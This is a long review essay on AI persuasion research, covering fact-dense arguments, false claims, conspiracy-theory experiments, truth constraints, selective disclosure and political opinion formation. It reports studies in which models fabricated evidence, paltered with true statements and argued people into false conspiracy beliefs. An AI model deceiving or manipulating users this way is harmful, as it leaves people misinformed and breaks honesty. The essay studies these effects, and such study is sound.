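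False claims might be the reason these models persuade so well, since an invented statistic can fit an argument perfectly. Or inaccuracy might be a by-product of making more claims, because a model that has used its most reliable facts may produce less reliable ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the by-product explanation. When they told one open-source model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it hardly tested how persuasive fabrication can be. A more useful comparison across all their conditions found that those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims.

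The 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers suggest that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, but only 75% when they counted just the accurate claims. If false claims had no effect on listeners, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. With only 13 groups, part of that gap could be chance, but the researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact. If so, a persuader who has few facts can add made-up claims and lose little persuasiveness.

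### Do listeners notice false claims?

After each conversation in the 2026 experiments, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants also felt they had learned a lot from conversations with more inaccurate claims, as they did from conversations with more accurate claims.

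These results can't show how often a persuader leaves people worse informed, because political attitudes can't be scored as right or wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, where answers can be scored. In the first experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant, who earned money for succeeding, or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers knew only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful. A second experiment used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

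| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 pp | −15.1 pp |
| Paid human persuaders | +7.8 pp | −7.8 pp |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 pp | −17.5 pp |

Both models seem to do more harm when they mislead than good when they help, but accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. In the first experiment, people working alone got 70% of the questions right. Claude's truthful arguments removed about two-fifths of the errors, while its deceptive arguments spoiled only about a fifth of the correct answers, so the truthful arguments had a larger effect relative to the room for change.

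Jones, Wong and their co-workers found that this advantage depends on how sure people already are of their answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. Pooling four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth raised an AI's success rate by about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% sure of their original answer, but by only about 1 point among people who were 50% sure. Most of the difference came from people who were right and confident, because they were hard to talk out of their answer. People who were unsure moved almost as easily towards a wrong answer as towards a right one.

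Seeing an AI make mistakes protects people only if they find out that it was wrong. In one of the experiments, each participant had four conversations with an AI that was either always right or always wrong. In a fifth conversation, the AI argued against a correct answer that the participant was very sure of. When participants had been shown the right answer after each earlier conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. A voter who hears six claims about water pipes isn't told afterwards which were true, so her position is closer to that of the participants without feedback.

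Liu and colleagues found that people grew warier over the ten questions. Claude's success rate fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but showed no clear decline when it argued for right ones. Quiz takers who stayed confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments also followed its later advice less often. Knowing some of the answers let them see that Claude was sometimes wrong, and they then trusted it less on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

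### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In the conspiracy experiments described so far, the AI argued against the theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also had it argue in favor, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a revised version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Across four experiments, 3,996 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so when the AI argued for a theory, it was nearly always arguing for a false one.

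The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, also allowed to invent evidence, and found a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9 points. Neither experiment showed a clear difference in size between the rise and the fall. Neither had a control group, but ordinary drift in ratings could not explain why belief moved in opposite directions depending on which side the AI argued.

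One participant in the second experiment described a theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The participant's belief rating rose from 49 to 99 after the AI presented several pieces of fabricated evidence. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory was then told that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. This participant's rating dropped to 10. Across the first experiment as a whole, the correction left belief about 6 points below its starting level. People can evidently lose a false belief they picked up from an AI, but someone first has to tell them that the AI was lying.

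Large changes were more common when the AI did argue for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it persuaded a smaller number to drop it altogether.

### Telling the AI to be truthful

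In a third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. They call this a truth constraint. They had an AI fact-checker score the claims supporting each side, and counted a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100.

| Experiment | False claims for the theory | False claims against it | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against |
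|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | 11.8% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 22.8% | 4.5% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, truth constraint | 5.9% | 4.0% | +4.55 | −10.98 |

The constraint cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed the effect of arguing against it. Part of the reduction came from the model not trying to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. Often it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory instead. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations.

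The model was also less persuasive when it did as instructed. In those conversations, its effect was about 64% of its effect in the second experiment, which implies a rise of nearly 8 points. By this rough arithmetic, having to use true claims reduced the rise by about 4 points, and switching sides reduced it by another 3. The estimate could be somewhat off, because the model may have kept arguing mainly for the theories that are easiest to defend with true facts.

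The comparison between experiments also has weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister the third experiment (publicly commit to an analysis beforehand), and they recruited its participants separately, who were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. The comparison between arguing for and against within the third experiment is sounder because the researchers assigned the sides at random.

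Even under the constraint, belief in theories that were nearly all false rose by 4.55 points. A few false claims remained, but Costello and colleagues think the model was also paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two unrelated truths side by side. Belief still rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims for a theory, by more than 10 points in each of the first two experiments and about 5 in the third.

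True statements can together suggest a false conclusion. During the Cold War, the US Army sprayed a chemical over American cities to study how a biological weapon might spread. Some governments pay aircraft operators to release particles into clouds to make rain. Aircraft exhaust contains more than water. All three statements are true, and someone who hears them together may well conclude that the white trails behind airliners come from a secret spraying programme. But all three would be just as true if the trails were ordinary condensation. A fact supports a conclusion only if we would be less likely to find it if the conclusion were false, and a fact-checker who checks each sentence separately doesn't test that.

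Misleading statements are harder to identify than false ones. Two researchers working with Jones independently coded conversations, and they agreed less about which contained misleading statements than about any other feature, including which contained false ones. The AI in those experiments was allowed to lie, and only 1.4% of conversations contained misleading statements without false ones. Being allowed to lie may make paltering (misleading people with true statements) unnecessary. If so, experiments that allow lying will reveal little about how well a model can palter.

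### Some models refuse to argue for a falsehood

Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment compared four models that had their developers' normal safeguards in place. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims for the theory | Change in belief |
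|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations and openly refused in another 16%, so people who talked with it ended up believing the theory less. The other three models usually complied, so whether an AI persuades people toward the truth depends partly on its developer's choices. The results also fit the evidence that false claims aren't especially persuasive. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief in the theory at least as much. However, this comparison can't settle the question, because it covers only four models and they differ in many other ways.

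It seems to take more to make people repeat a claim publicly than to make them think it might be true. In the same experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok had argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, and Gemini produced no clear change.

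Requiring an AI to say only true things may limit its persuasion much less in ordinary politics than when it argues for a false theory. Few facts support a false theory, so banning lies removes many of the best arguments for it. In a dispute over a water bond or a minimum wage, each side usually has more true facts than it could use in a nine-minute conversation, so an AI that must be accurate can still argue for either side by choosing which facts to mention.

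### How a choice of true facts steers belief

The effect of selective disclosure, which means stating only the true facts that favour one conclusion, can be calculated. Suppose that the voter from the earlier example wants to know whether replacing the pipes would save the water district more than it costs. She starts with even odds. There are ten relevant facts, six in favour and four against. Each favourable fact is 1.5 times as likely to hold if the project would pay for itself as if it would not. This number is the fact's likelihood ratio. Each unfavourable fact has a likelihood ratio of 1/1.5. If the facts are independent of one another, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

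odds afterwards = odds beforehand × the likelihood ratio of each fact she hears

| Facts she hears | Odds afterwards | Probability that the project pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.5⁶ ÷ 1.5⁴ = 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Only the six in favour | 1.5⁶ = 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| Only the four against | 1 ÷ 1.5⁴ = 0.2 to 1 | 16% |

Two truthful chatbots could therefore leave her at 92% or at 16%, although the evidence as a whole supports 69%. Her only error is selection neglect, treating the evidence she was shown as if it were all there is.

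A listener who knows how a chatbot chose its facts can avoid this error. If the voter knows that there are ten facts of equal strength and that the chatbot mentions every favourable one, she can work out that the four it left out are unfavourable. She then divides her odds of 11.4 to 1 by 1.5⁴ and gets 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

Her correction depends on knowing how many facts there are. The same six favourable facts should leave her at 84% if there were only eight in total, and at 50% if there were twelve. With a chatbot that has learned from a vast amount of text, she has little idea of the total. If it could find six favourable facts for either side of almost any question, then the six it found are no evidence, and she should stay at even odds. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, because an AI can find twenty good facts for nearly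 anything, while a human speaker has to work to find that many and may be unable to if the case is weak.

### True stories about vaccines

Selective truths can have a large effect on the public even when nobody sets out to mislead. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) studied links about vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. They ran experiments to measure how reading such content changed people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then used the results and the number of people who had seen each link to predict the effect of 13,206 links.

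Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced vaccination intentions more per view than other vaccine content, but few people saw them. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content reduced intentions 46 times as much in total. Much of it came from mainstream news outlets. One of the most widely seen stories, which reached nearly 55 million people on Facebook, was a *Chicago Tribune* report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination and that health officials were investigating.

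The headline was accurate, but readers could not judge what it meant without knowing how many vaccinated people would have died anyway. If 1% of a population dies each year, then among ten million newly vaccinated people, nearly 4,000 will die within two weeks for unrelated reasons, and a newspaper could truthfully report any of those deaths. The figure of 46 is a prediction from a model of people's intentions to get vaccinated, not a count of people who skipped a vaccine. Some of the unflagged content may also have been false without fact-checkers noticing. Even so, the figure is large enough to suggest that most of the influence would have remained if the false claims had been removed.

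### Should silence make listeners suspicious?

The economist Milgrom argued in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that selective disclosure should fail. In one example, a seller has a product whose quality ranges from 1 to 10, with each level equally likely. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but cannot lie, and the buyer pays what she expects the product to be worth.

If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect the average quality, 5.5, so sellers with a quality of 6 or more would do better to reveal it. Once they do, the buyer infers that a silent seller's quality is between 1 and 5, and expects 3. Sellers at 4 and 5 then gain by revealing theirs, which lowers the expected quality of the remaining silent sellers to 2. The seller at 3 reveals next, then the seller at 2. Only the seller at 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the buyer correctly assumes that a silent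 seller has the lowest quality.

If the water voter reasoned like this buyer, a chatbot could not help its case by leaving out the $15 million that the district never spent. She would notice that it had said nothing about leftover money and assume that there was some. But the argument needs conditions that conversations with AI often lack:

- She has to know that the chatbot has the information. Silence from a speaker who may simply not know is much weaker evidence.
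- She has to think of the question. A voter who has never wondered about the last bond won't notice that nobody mentioned it.
- The chatbot must be unable to lie, or she must be able to check what it says.
- Mentioning a fact must cost little. In a short conversation, even an honest speaker leaves out most of what is relevant.

A buyer can ask a chatbot what it has left out, which she can't do with a seller's brochure. That helps only if she suspects that something is missing and the chatbot's answer is honest.

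In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Enke tested whether people correct for information they don't see. Participants estimated the average of a set of numbers, some of which were hidden. The computer tended to hide numbers that contradicted a participant's first impression, and participants knew the rule. Suppose there are six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and someone sees only 110, 130 and 150. These average 130, but if she knows that the hidden three are all below 100, her best guess for each is 70, which makes the overall average 100. Many participants just averaged the numbers they could see. Follow-up tests suggested that, for many, the hidden numbers never came to mind, and the mistake was more common when the task was more complex.

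A persuasive conversation is far more complex than averaging six numbers, and usually nobody explains how the facts were selected. Orchinik and Rand came close to explaining this in their warnings, which roughly halved attitude change. People therefore do seem to discount facts when they remember that a speaker may be selecting them. We can't tell whether they discounted the facts by the right amount, because they weren't told how many the model would leave out, and nobody worked out what all the facts together would support.

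### Persuading a judge who knows everything about the method

A speaker can influence even a listener who makes no mistakes of this kind, by choosing which evidence to gather. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) for a listener who knows what the speaker wants, knows exactly how the speaker gathered the evidence, and hears every result.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who convicts anyone at least 50% likely to be guilty. Out of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, each defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and the judge acquits them all. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better by choosing a test that is good at detecting guilt but bad at clearing the innocent. Suppose that the test incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of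 the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant's chance of being guilty is then

30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%

which is just enough, so the judge convicts 60 people. She knows that half of them are innocent. The prosecutor has told no lies and has hidden no results, and the judge has reasoned perfectly. Yet the test does her no good. Without it, she would have judged 70 of the 100 cases correctly and wrongly freed 30 guilty people. With it, she still judges 70 correctly, but now convicts 30 innocent ones.

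An AI could influence people in a similar way by choosing which comparison to make or which study to look up. It might compare the water measure with a neighbouring district's successful project instead of doing the calculations for the district's own pipes. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* used Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory to test and train models as persuaders, in tasks built from records of people persuading each other. The leading models used strategies that matched the theory's predictions, and even small models became much more persuasive with further training.

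However, the judge example describes a more limited influence than researchers have found in AI conversations. Her belief ends at 50% for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40, which averages 30%, where she started. The prosecutor can change how her beliefs spread around that average, but cannot raise it. When the AI in Costello and colleagues' first two experiments argued for conspiracy theories, it raised average belief by 13.6 and 11.9 points, although nearly all the theories were false. Unlike the judge, those participants had not seen the speaker's instructions, and they took the AI's evidence largely at face value.

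## Why does a little background knowledge move opinion on issues people rarely think about?

How much a selection of facts changes someone's opinion depends on what they already know. The voter who asked about the water pipes started with one relevant thought, her dislike of public debt, and six new facts easily outnumbered it. Six facts about Donald Trump would have added to hundreds of things she had already heard about him. Political scientists have studied weakly held opinions since the 1960s, and their work helps explain why an AI conversation can have a small effect on one question and a large effect on another.

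### Opinions that change between interviews

Researchers interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and asked them the same policy questions each time. Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that only about 13 in 20 people took the same side on a typical question in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse guessed from congressional voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have been consistent.

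People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse saw that this pattern would occur if some people never changed their minds and everyone else answered at random. This explanation fitted the data almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power. It fitted the other questions roughly, probably because a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

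If a share *s* of people have settled opinions and the rest toss a coin, then

share taking the same side twice = *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2

For 13 people in 20, *s*, the share of people with a settled view, is 30%. Under this simple version of the model, the other 70% had no settled view on a typical policy question. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion about housing and power.

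Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of this instability even if people had real opinions. Converse had partly anticipated this objection by looking at people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that issue were much more stable, so the questions worked well enough for people who cared. This doesn't rule out Achen's explanation, since people who care about an issue may also cope better with a vague question. In *Belief Systems Today*, a later review of the debate, Donald Kinder argues that the lack of information Converse found persists, but that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention.

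If Converse was even partly right that many people have no real opinion on many political issues, a chatbot discussing an obscure ballot measure is often talking to someone who has no opinion to change. Someone who first rates the measure 50 out of 100 may see merit on both sides, or may never have thought about it and picked the middle of the scale because it seemed safe.

### Answering from whatever comes to mind

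A less bleak explanation is that people have too many half-formed opinions rather than none. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people are conflicted over most political issues and answer survey questions from whatever ideas come to mind first. Someone may sincerely oppose a bond to fund water pipes in March because she has just paid a large water bill, then sincerely support it in June because a burst main has flooded her street.

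Zaller developed this idea in his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He used the term "consideration" for any reason for taking a side. He described opinion as the result of three steps, in which people receive some of the messages in circulation, accept some of those, and answer a question by sampling from the considerations they have accepted.

A simple average shows why a new consideration counts for more when few others compete with it. Suppose someone has *n* considerations that average out at 50, and a chatbot adds one that points all the way to 100. If she gives them equal weight,

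new attitude = (50*n* + 100) ÷ (*n* + 1)

With two earlier considerations she moves to 67, and with twenty she moves to 52. If the chatbot adds six such considerations, she moves to 88 with two earlier considerations and to 62 with twenty.

Zaller also thought that people resist a message only when they know enough to see that it conflicts with their values. A voter who dislikes public debt can object to a bond on those grounds only if she knows it is public debt. Knowledge protects people from persuasion in two ways, by supplying competing considerations and by helping them reject unwelcome ones. However, people who know little about politics usually hear fewer political messages, so they may be easy to persuade but rarely persuaded. The invented figures below show the chance of receiving a message multiplied by the chance of accepting it.

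| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it if received | Chance of changing in ordinary life | Chance of changing in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Moderately attentive people change their opinions most in ordinary life, but the least attentive change most in experiments where researchers pay everyone to read the message. AI persuasion experiments work this way, so they probably overstate how much chatbots influence people who would never ask one about politics.

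In a later review of his own book, Zaller judged the model sound but thought he had exaggerated the importance of the opinions it explains, which are survey answers on issues where people follow political leaders. He also thought he had given too little weight to opinions that leaders cannot easily shape.

### How two people can respond differently to the same evidence

Someone can also reason well and still move a long way on an unfamiliar issue. Suppose two people rate a policy at 50 and receive the same evidence pointing to 80. We can treat each rating as a guess at the rating the person would give if she were fully informed, even though an attitude isn't an estimate of a fact. We can express the uncertainty in each guess as a standard deviation. A standard deviation of 20 means there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the fully informed rating lies within 20 points of the guess.

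Let the evidence have a standard deviation of 20. One person has barely thought about the policy, so her starting opinion, or prior, also has a standard deviation of 20. The other has followed the issue for years, and his prior has a standard deviation of 5. If all the uncertainties follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

new rating = old rating + share × (evidence − old rating)

share = prior SD² ÷ (prior SD² + evidence SD²)

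| | Prior SD | Share of the distance moved | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prior | 20 | 400 ÷ 800 = 50% | 65 |
| Firm prior | 5 | 25 ÷ 425 = 6% | about 52 |

Both people heard the same thing, believed it equally and made no mistakes. The man with the firm prior would need sixteen independent pieces of evidence of this quality to reach 65. So people are not necessarily gullible if their opinions move a lot on an unfamiliar issue, or closed-minded if their opinions move little on a familiar one.

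However, evidence for the opposite side would move both people just as far. If it had pointed to 20 instead of 80, the woman with the weak prior would have ended at 35 and the man at about 48. If two speakers argued opposite sides, people like her would end up 30 points apart depending on which one they heard, and people like him less than 4. The calculation also assumes that people take the evidence at face value. If she knew that a chatbot had selected the evidence for 80 to support one side, she might double its standard deviation to 40, and would then move only to 56.

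A firm prior doesn't have to be based on knowledge either. The formula gives the same answer whether the man has read every report on the policy or is just loyal to the party that proposed it.

### What would people think if they knew more?

Before AI persuasion experiments, political scientists had tried to estimate how much missing knowledge distorts public opinion. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. Interviewers had rated how well informed about politics each respondent seemed. Bartels worked out how people with various social characteristics voted at each level of information, then predicted how every respondent would have voted at the highest level.

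On average, someone's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed from the simulated "fully informed" probability by about 10 percentage points. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Presidents seeking re-election, or the candidate of their party, did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats did almost 2 points better.

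Scott Althaus used a similar method to study policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). He found that a fully informed public would look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others, so informing people wouldn't consistently help one side.

These simulations assume that an uninformed person who learned more would think like an informed person of the same age, sex, income and so on. But people who follow politics closely may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust government, and the simulations would count the effects of those differences as effects of knowledge. The simulated opinions also reflect only what the best-informed people in the survey knew, and those people may have followed mainly one side's arguments. Deliberative polls, which give people balanced briefings and time for discussion, measure informed opinion more directly.

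### Facts about the policy itself

General political knowledge may be the wrong thing to measure. Someone can name every member of the cabinet and still believe that foreign aid takes up a fifth of the federal budget. Martin Gilens, in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), therefore studied facts about particular policies. In survey experiments, he told a random half of the respondents that the crime rate had been falling for years, or that foreign aid makes up less than 1% of federal spending. Those told about crime were less supportive of spending more to build prisons, and those told about aid were less supportive of cutting it.

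This is good evidence for the claim that facts themselves persuade, because one sentence of true information changed opinions without a persuasive conversation around it. But the facts had the most effect on people with the highest general knowledge. If ignorance made people easy to persuade, the effect should have been largest among those with the lowest.

A plausible explanation is that general knowledge helps people see what a fact implies. In the weighted-sum formula for attitudes, a new fact changes a belief, but the attitude changes only if the person connects that belief with the policy. Politically knowledgeable people are more likely to make this connection unaided, even though the specific fact may be as new to them as to anyone else. A chatbot can supply the connection by explaining why a fact matters, while a survey that presents only a statistic does not. That might be why less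 knowledgeable people respond more to AI conversations than Gilens' results suggest, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Facts also change opinion less when people already hold a wrong belief with confidence. For *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (2000), James Kuklinski and colleagues asked Illinois residents about welfare, including how many families received it and how much of the federal budget it took. Many people were badly wrong, and those furthest off were often the most confident. When the researchers gave one group the correct facts before asking for its policy views, those views were no different from everyone else's.

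In a further experiment, Kuklinski and colleagues first asked people what share of the budget went to welfare and what share should. They then told half of them the true figure, which was often lower than the share people had just said they wanted. This time, learning the true figure increased support for welfare spending. A correction evidently works better when people can't avoid noticing that it contradicts what they just said. A chatbot can do the same by replying directly to a mistaken figure that someone has typed.

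Research on immigration gives less support to the idea that persuasion is mainly a matter of supplying information. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin report seven survey experiments, conducted over eleven years, that tested whether learning the true number makes people feel less threatened. People who received the correct figures lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

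So people can learn a new and relevant fact, believe it and keep their opinion. Their attitudes may never have depended on the number of immigrants, and a person who overestimates the number may do so because she already dislikes immigration. Immigration is also one of the most familiar subjects in American politics, so a single statistic may carry little weight against everything people have heard about wages, borders and crime. The seven experiments can't separate these explanations.

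### Presidents and psychedelics

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), compared AI persuasion across four contests, some much more familiar to voters than others. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a randomly chosen candidate. They discussed the policy issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them.

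The researchers repeated this in 2025 with 1,530 Canadians choosing between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 2,118 Poles choosing between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. Their experiment on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure had 501 participants. People who began between 20 and 80 on the support scale talked with an AI that argued for a yes or a no vote. Those with more extreme views talked either with an AI that opposed them or with a control AI that argued cats are better than dogs.

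The elections had no such control group, so the clearest measure across all four contests is the gap between people who heard arguments for opposite sides.

| Contest | Gap between opposed AIs (points out of 100) | Gap when the AIs avoided facts |
|---|---|---|
| US president | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canadian federal election | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish president | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Psychedelics measure (people starting between 20 and 80) | 22.7 | Not tested |

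The share of people who said they would vote for Harris was about 3 percentage points higher after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI than after one with the pro-Trump AI. In Canada and Poland, the difference ranged from 6 to 10 points, depending on the candidate.

The gap on psychedelics is nearly eight times the gap in the presidential race, but this comparison overstates the difference between the contests because the 22.7 points come only from people who started near the middle and had room to move either way, while the presidential figure includes committed supporters who started at 0 or 100. The difference is still large among people who initially disagreed with the AI. Strong opponents of the ballot measure ended 14.8 points more favourable than similar people who had talked about cats and dogs. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*,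 Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump when an AI argued for him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris.

The strong opponents' results also show that an extreme opinion needn't be firm. Three-fifths of the Massachusetts participants began below 20 or above 80 on a measure that had received little attention. Strong supporters moved only 5.6 points when an AI argued against them, but the difference between supporters and opponents was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the researchers stopped drawing conclusions from it.

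The gaps in Canada and Poland were more than three times as large as in the United States, even though both were prominent national elections, so unfamiliarity may not explain everything. Some of the candidates were fairly new, since neither Carney nor Nawrocki had held elected office before 2025, whereas nearly every American adult already had a view of Trump. The researchers suggest this as one explanation in the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier draft of the study. They also mention that the American race had only two serious candidates, and that the American AI had the muddled task of winning opponents over to its candidate while also discouraging them from voting.

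The final ratings also suggest that opinions were more settled in the United States than in Canada or Poland. After accounting for people's first rating and the conversation they had, final ratings still varied with a standard deviation of about 17 points in Canada and Poland, but only about 11 in the United States. (These are rough estimates from the regressions that Lin and colleagues published.) This may be partly because many Americans started at the end of the scale, where ratings can move in only one direction. Still, the difference fits the updating example, in which people with firm priors move less in response to anything.

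Lin and colleagues also measured how much the Massachusetts conversations changed related opinions. Among people who began near the middle, the gap between those who heard opposite cases was 16.1 points on legalising psychedelics in general and 8.9 on legalising drugs. On cannabis, which Massachusetts had legalised years earlier, it was 2.6 points and could have been zero. There was no gap on whether states or the federal government should decide drug policy. People seem to have responded to the subject of the conversation rather than just becoming more agreeable. The effect on cannabis might be small because the issue is familiar, or because the conversation was about something else.

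### Arguing without facts

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the AIs to persuade without facts or evidence. This cut the gap between the effects of opposed AIs by nearly three-fifths in Canada and more than three-quarters in Poland. Other restrictions mattered much less. In Poland, the gap shrank by an estimated 1.6 points when the researchers told the AI not to tailor its arguments to the listener, and by 1.8 points when they left out their detailed advice on how to persuade. Either reduction could easily be chance.

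This supports the claim that facts account for much of the AI's persuasive effect, but as in the conspiracy experiment, the instructions forbade reasoning as well as facts. One reviewer called them "extremely lobotomizing" and asked to see what the AI had written. The researchers published examples, including one in which the AI compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water and then to a gardener. They also showed that the AI without facts used more storytelling and rapport-building.

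In Canada, fact-free arguments about captains and gardens still produced a gap of 4.2 points. Fact-based conversations about the American presidential race produced a gap of 2.9 points, though the difference between the two figures could be chance. If a nearly empty argument in one country can move people about as far as a factual one in another, then the size of an effect depends heavily on how easily the opinion could be changed, and is a poor measure of how much people learned.

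The study's largest effect, 22.7 points on psychedelics, lacks this test because nobody ran a version of that conversation without facts. Vargiu and Nai write that the AI models were instructed to remain factual. That is true of the election experiments, but the published instructions for the psychedelics AI don't mention facts or accuracy. The AI was told to tailor its arguments to the person's own reasoning. It probably used plenty of facts anyway, as AI persuaders usually do, but we don't know what share of the effect those facts produced.

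### Did less informed people move more?

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. That would fit both Zaller's account and the updating example. But the election surveys asked people how interested and involved they were in politics, and the published list of measures includes no test of what they knew. In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers say that politically involved people moved less in every experiment, and that people who trusted AI moved more. Even highly involved people moved somewhat.

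These analyses were exploratory, not planned in advance, and involvement is a poor measure of knowledge. Involved people do tend to know more, but they also tend to have stronger party loyalties and to have defended their opinions before. Any of these could make them harder to persuade. In the 2026 experiments with expert human persuaders, which did measure prior knowledge, the AI's lead over humans was modestly larger among people who knew less.

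People who know less about an issue may be easier to persuade for two reasons. They have more to learn from a set of facts, and they are worse at spotting claims that are false, irrelevant or one-sided. In Zaller's account, they accept more because they lack the knowledge to object. A chatbot would therefore have most success with these people whether it informed or misled them, so even a well-measured link between ignorance and persuasion would not show which it had done.

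### Are weak opinions just easy to push?

Large effects on obscure issues are weak evidence that people have been informed, because their answers also respond to things that carry almost no information. In American surveys from the 1980s, around a quarter of people or fewer said the government spent too little on "welfare", while nearly two-thirds said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". In another survey, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act, which the researchers had made up.

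Evidence that weak opinions are especially sensitive to wording is limited. In 1988, Jon Krosnick and Howard Schuman analysed many question-wording experiments and found that people with less intense, less important or less certain attitudes were mostly no more affected by wording than other people. If so, framing can also move fairly strong opinions.

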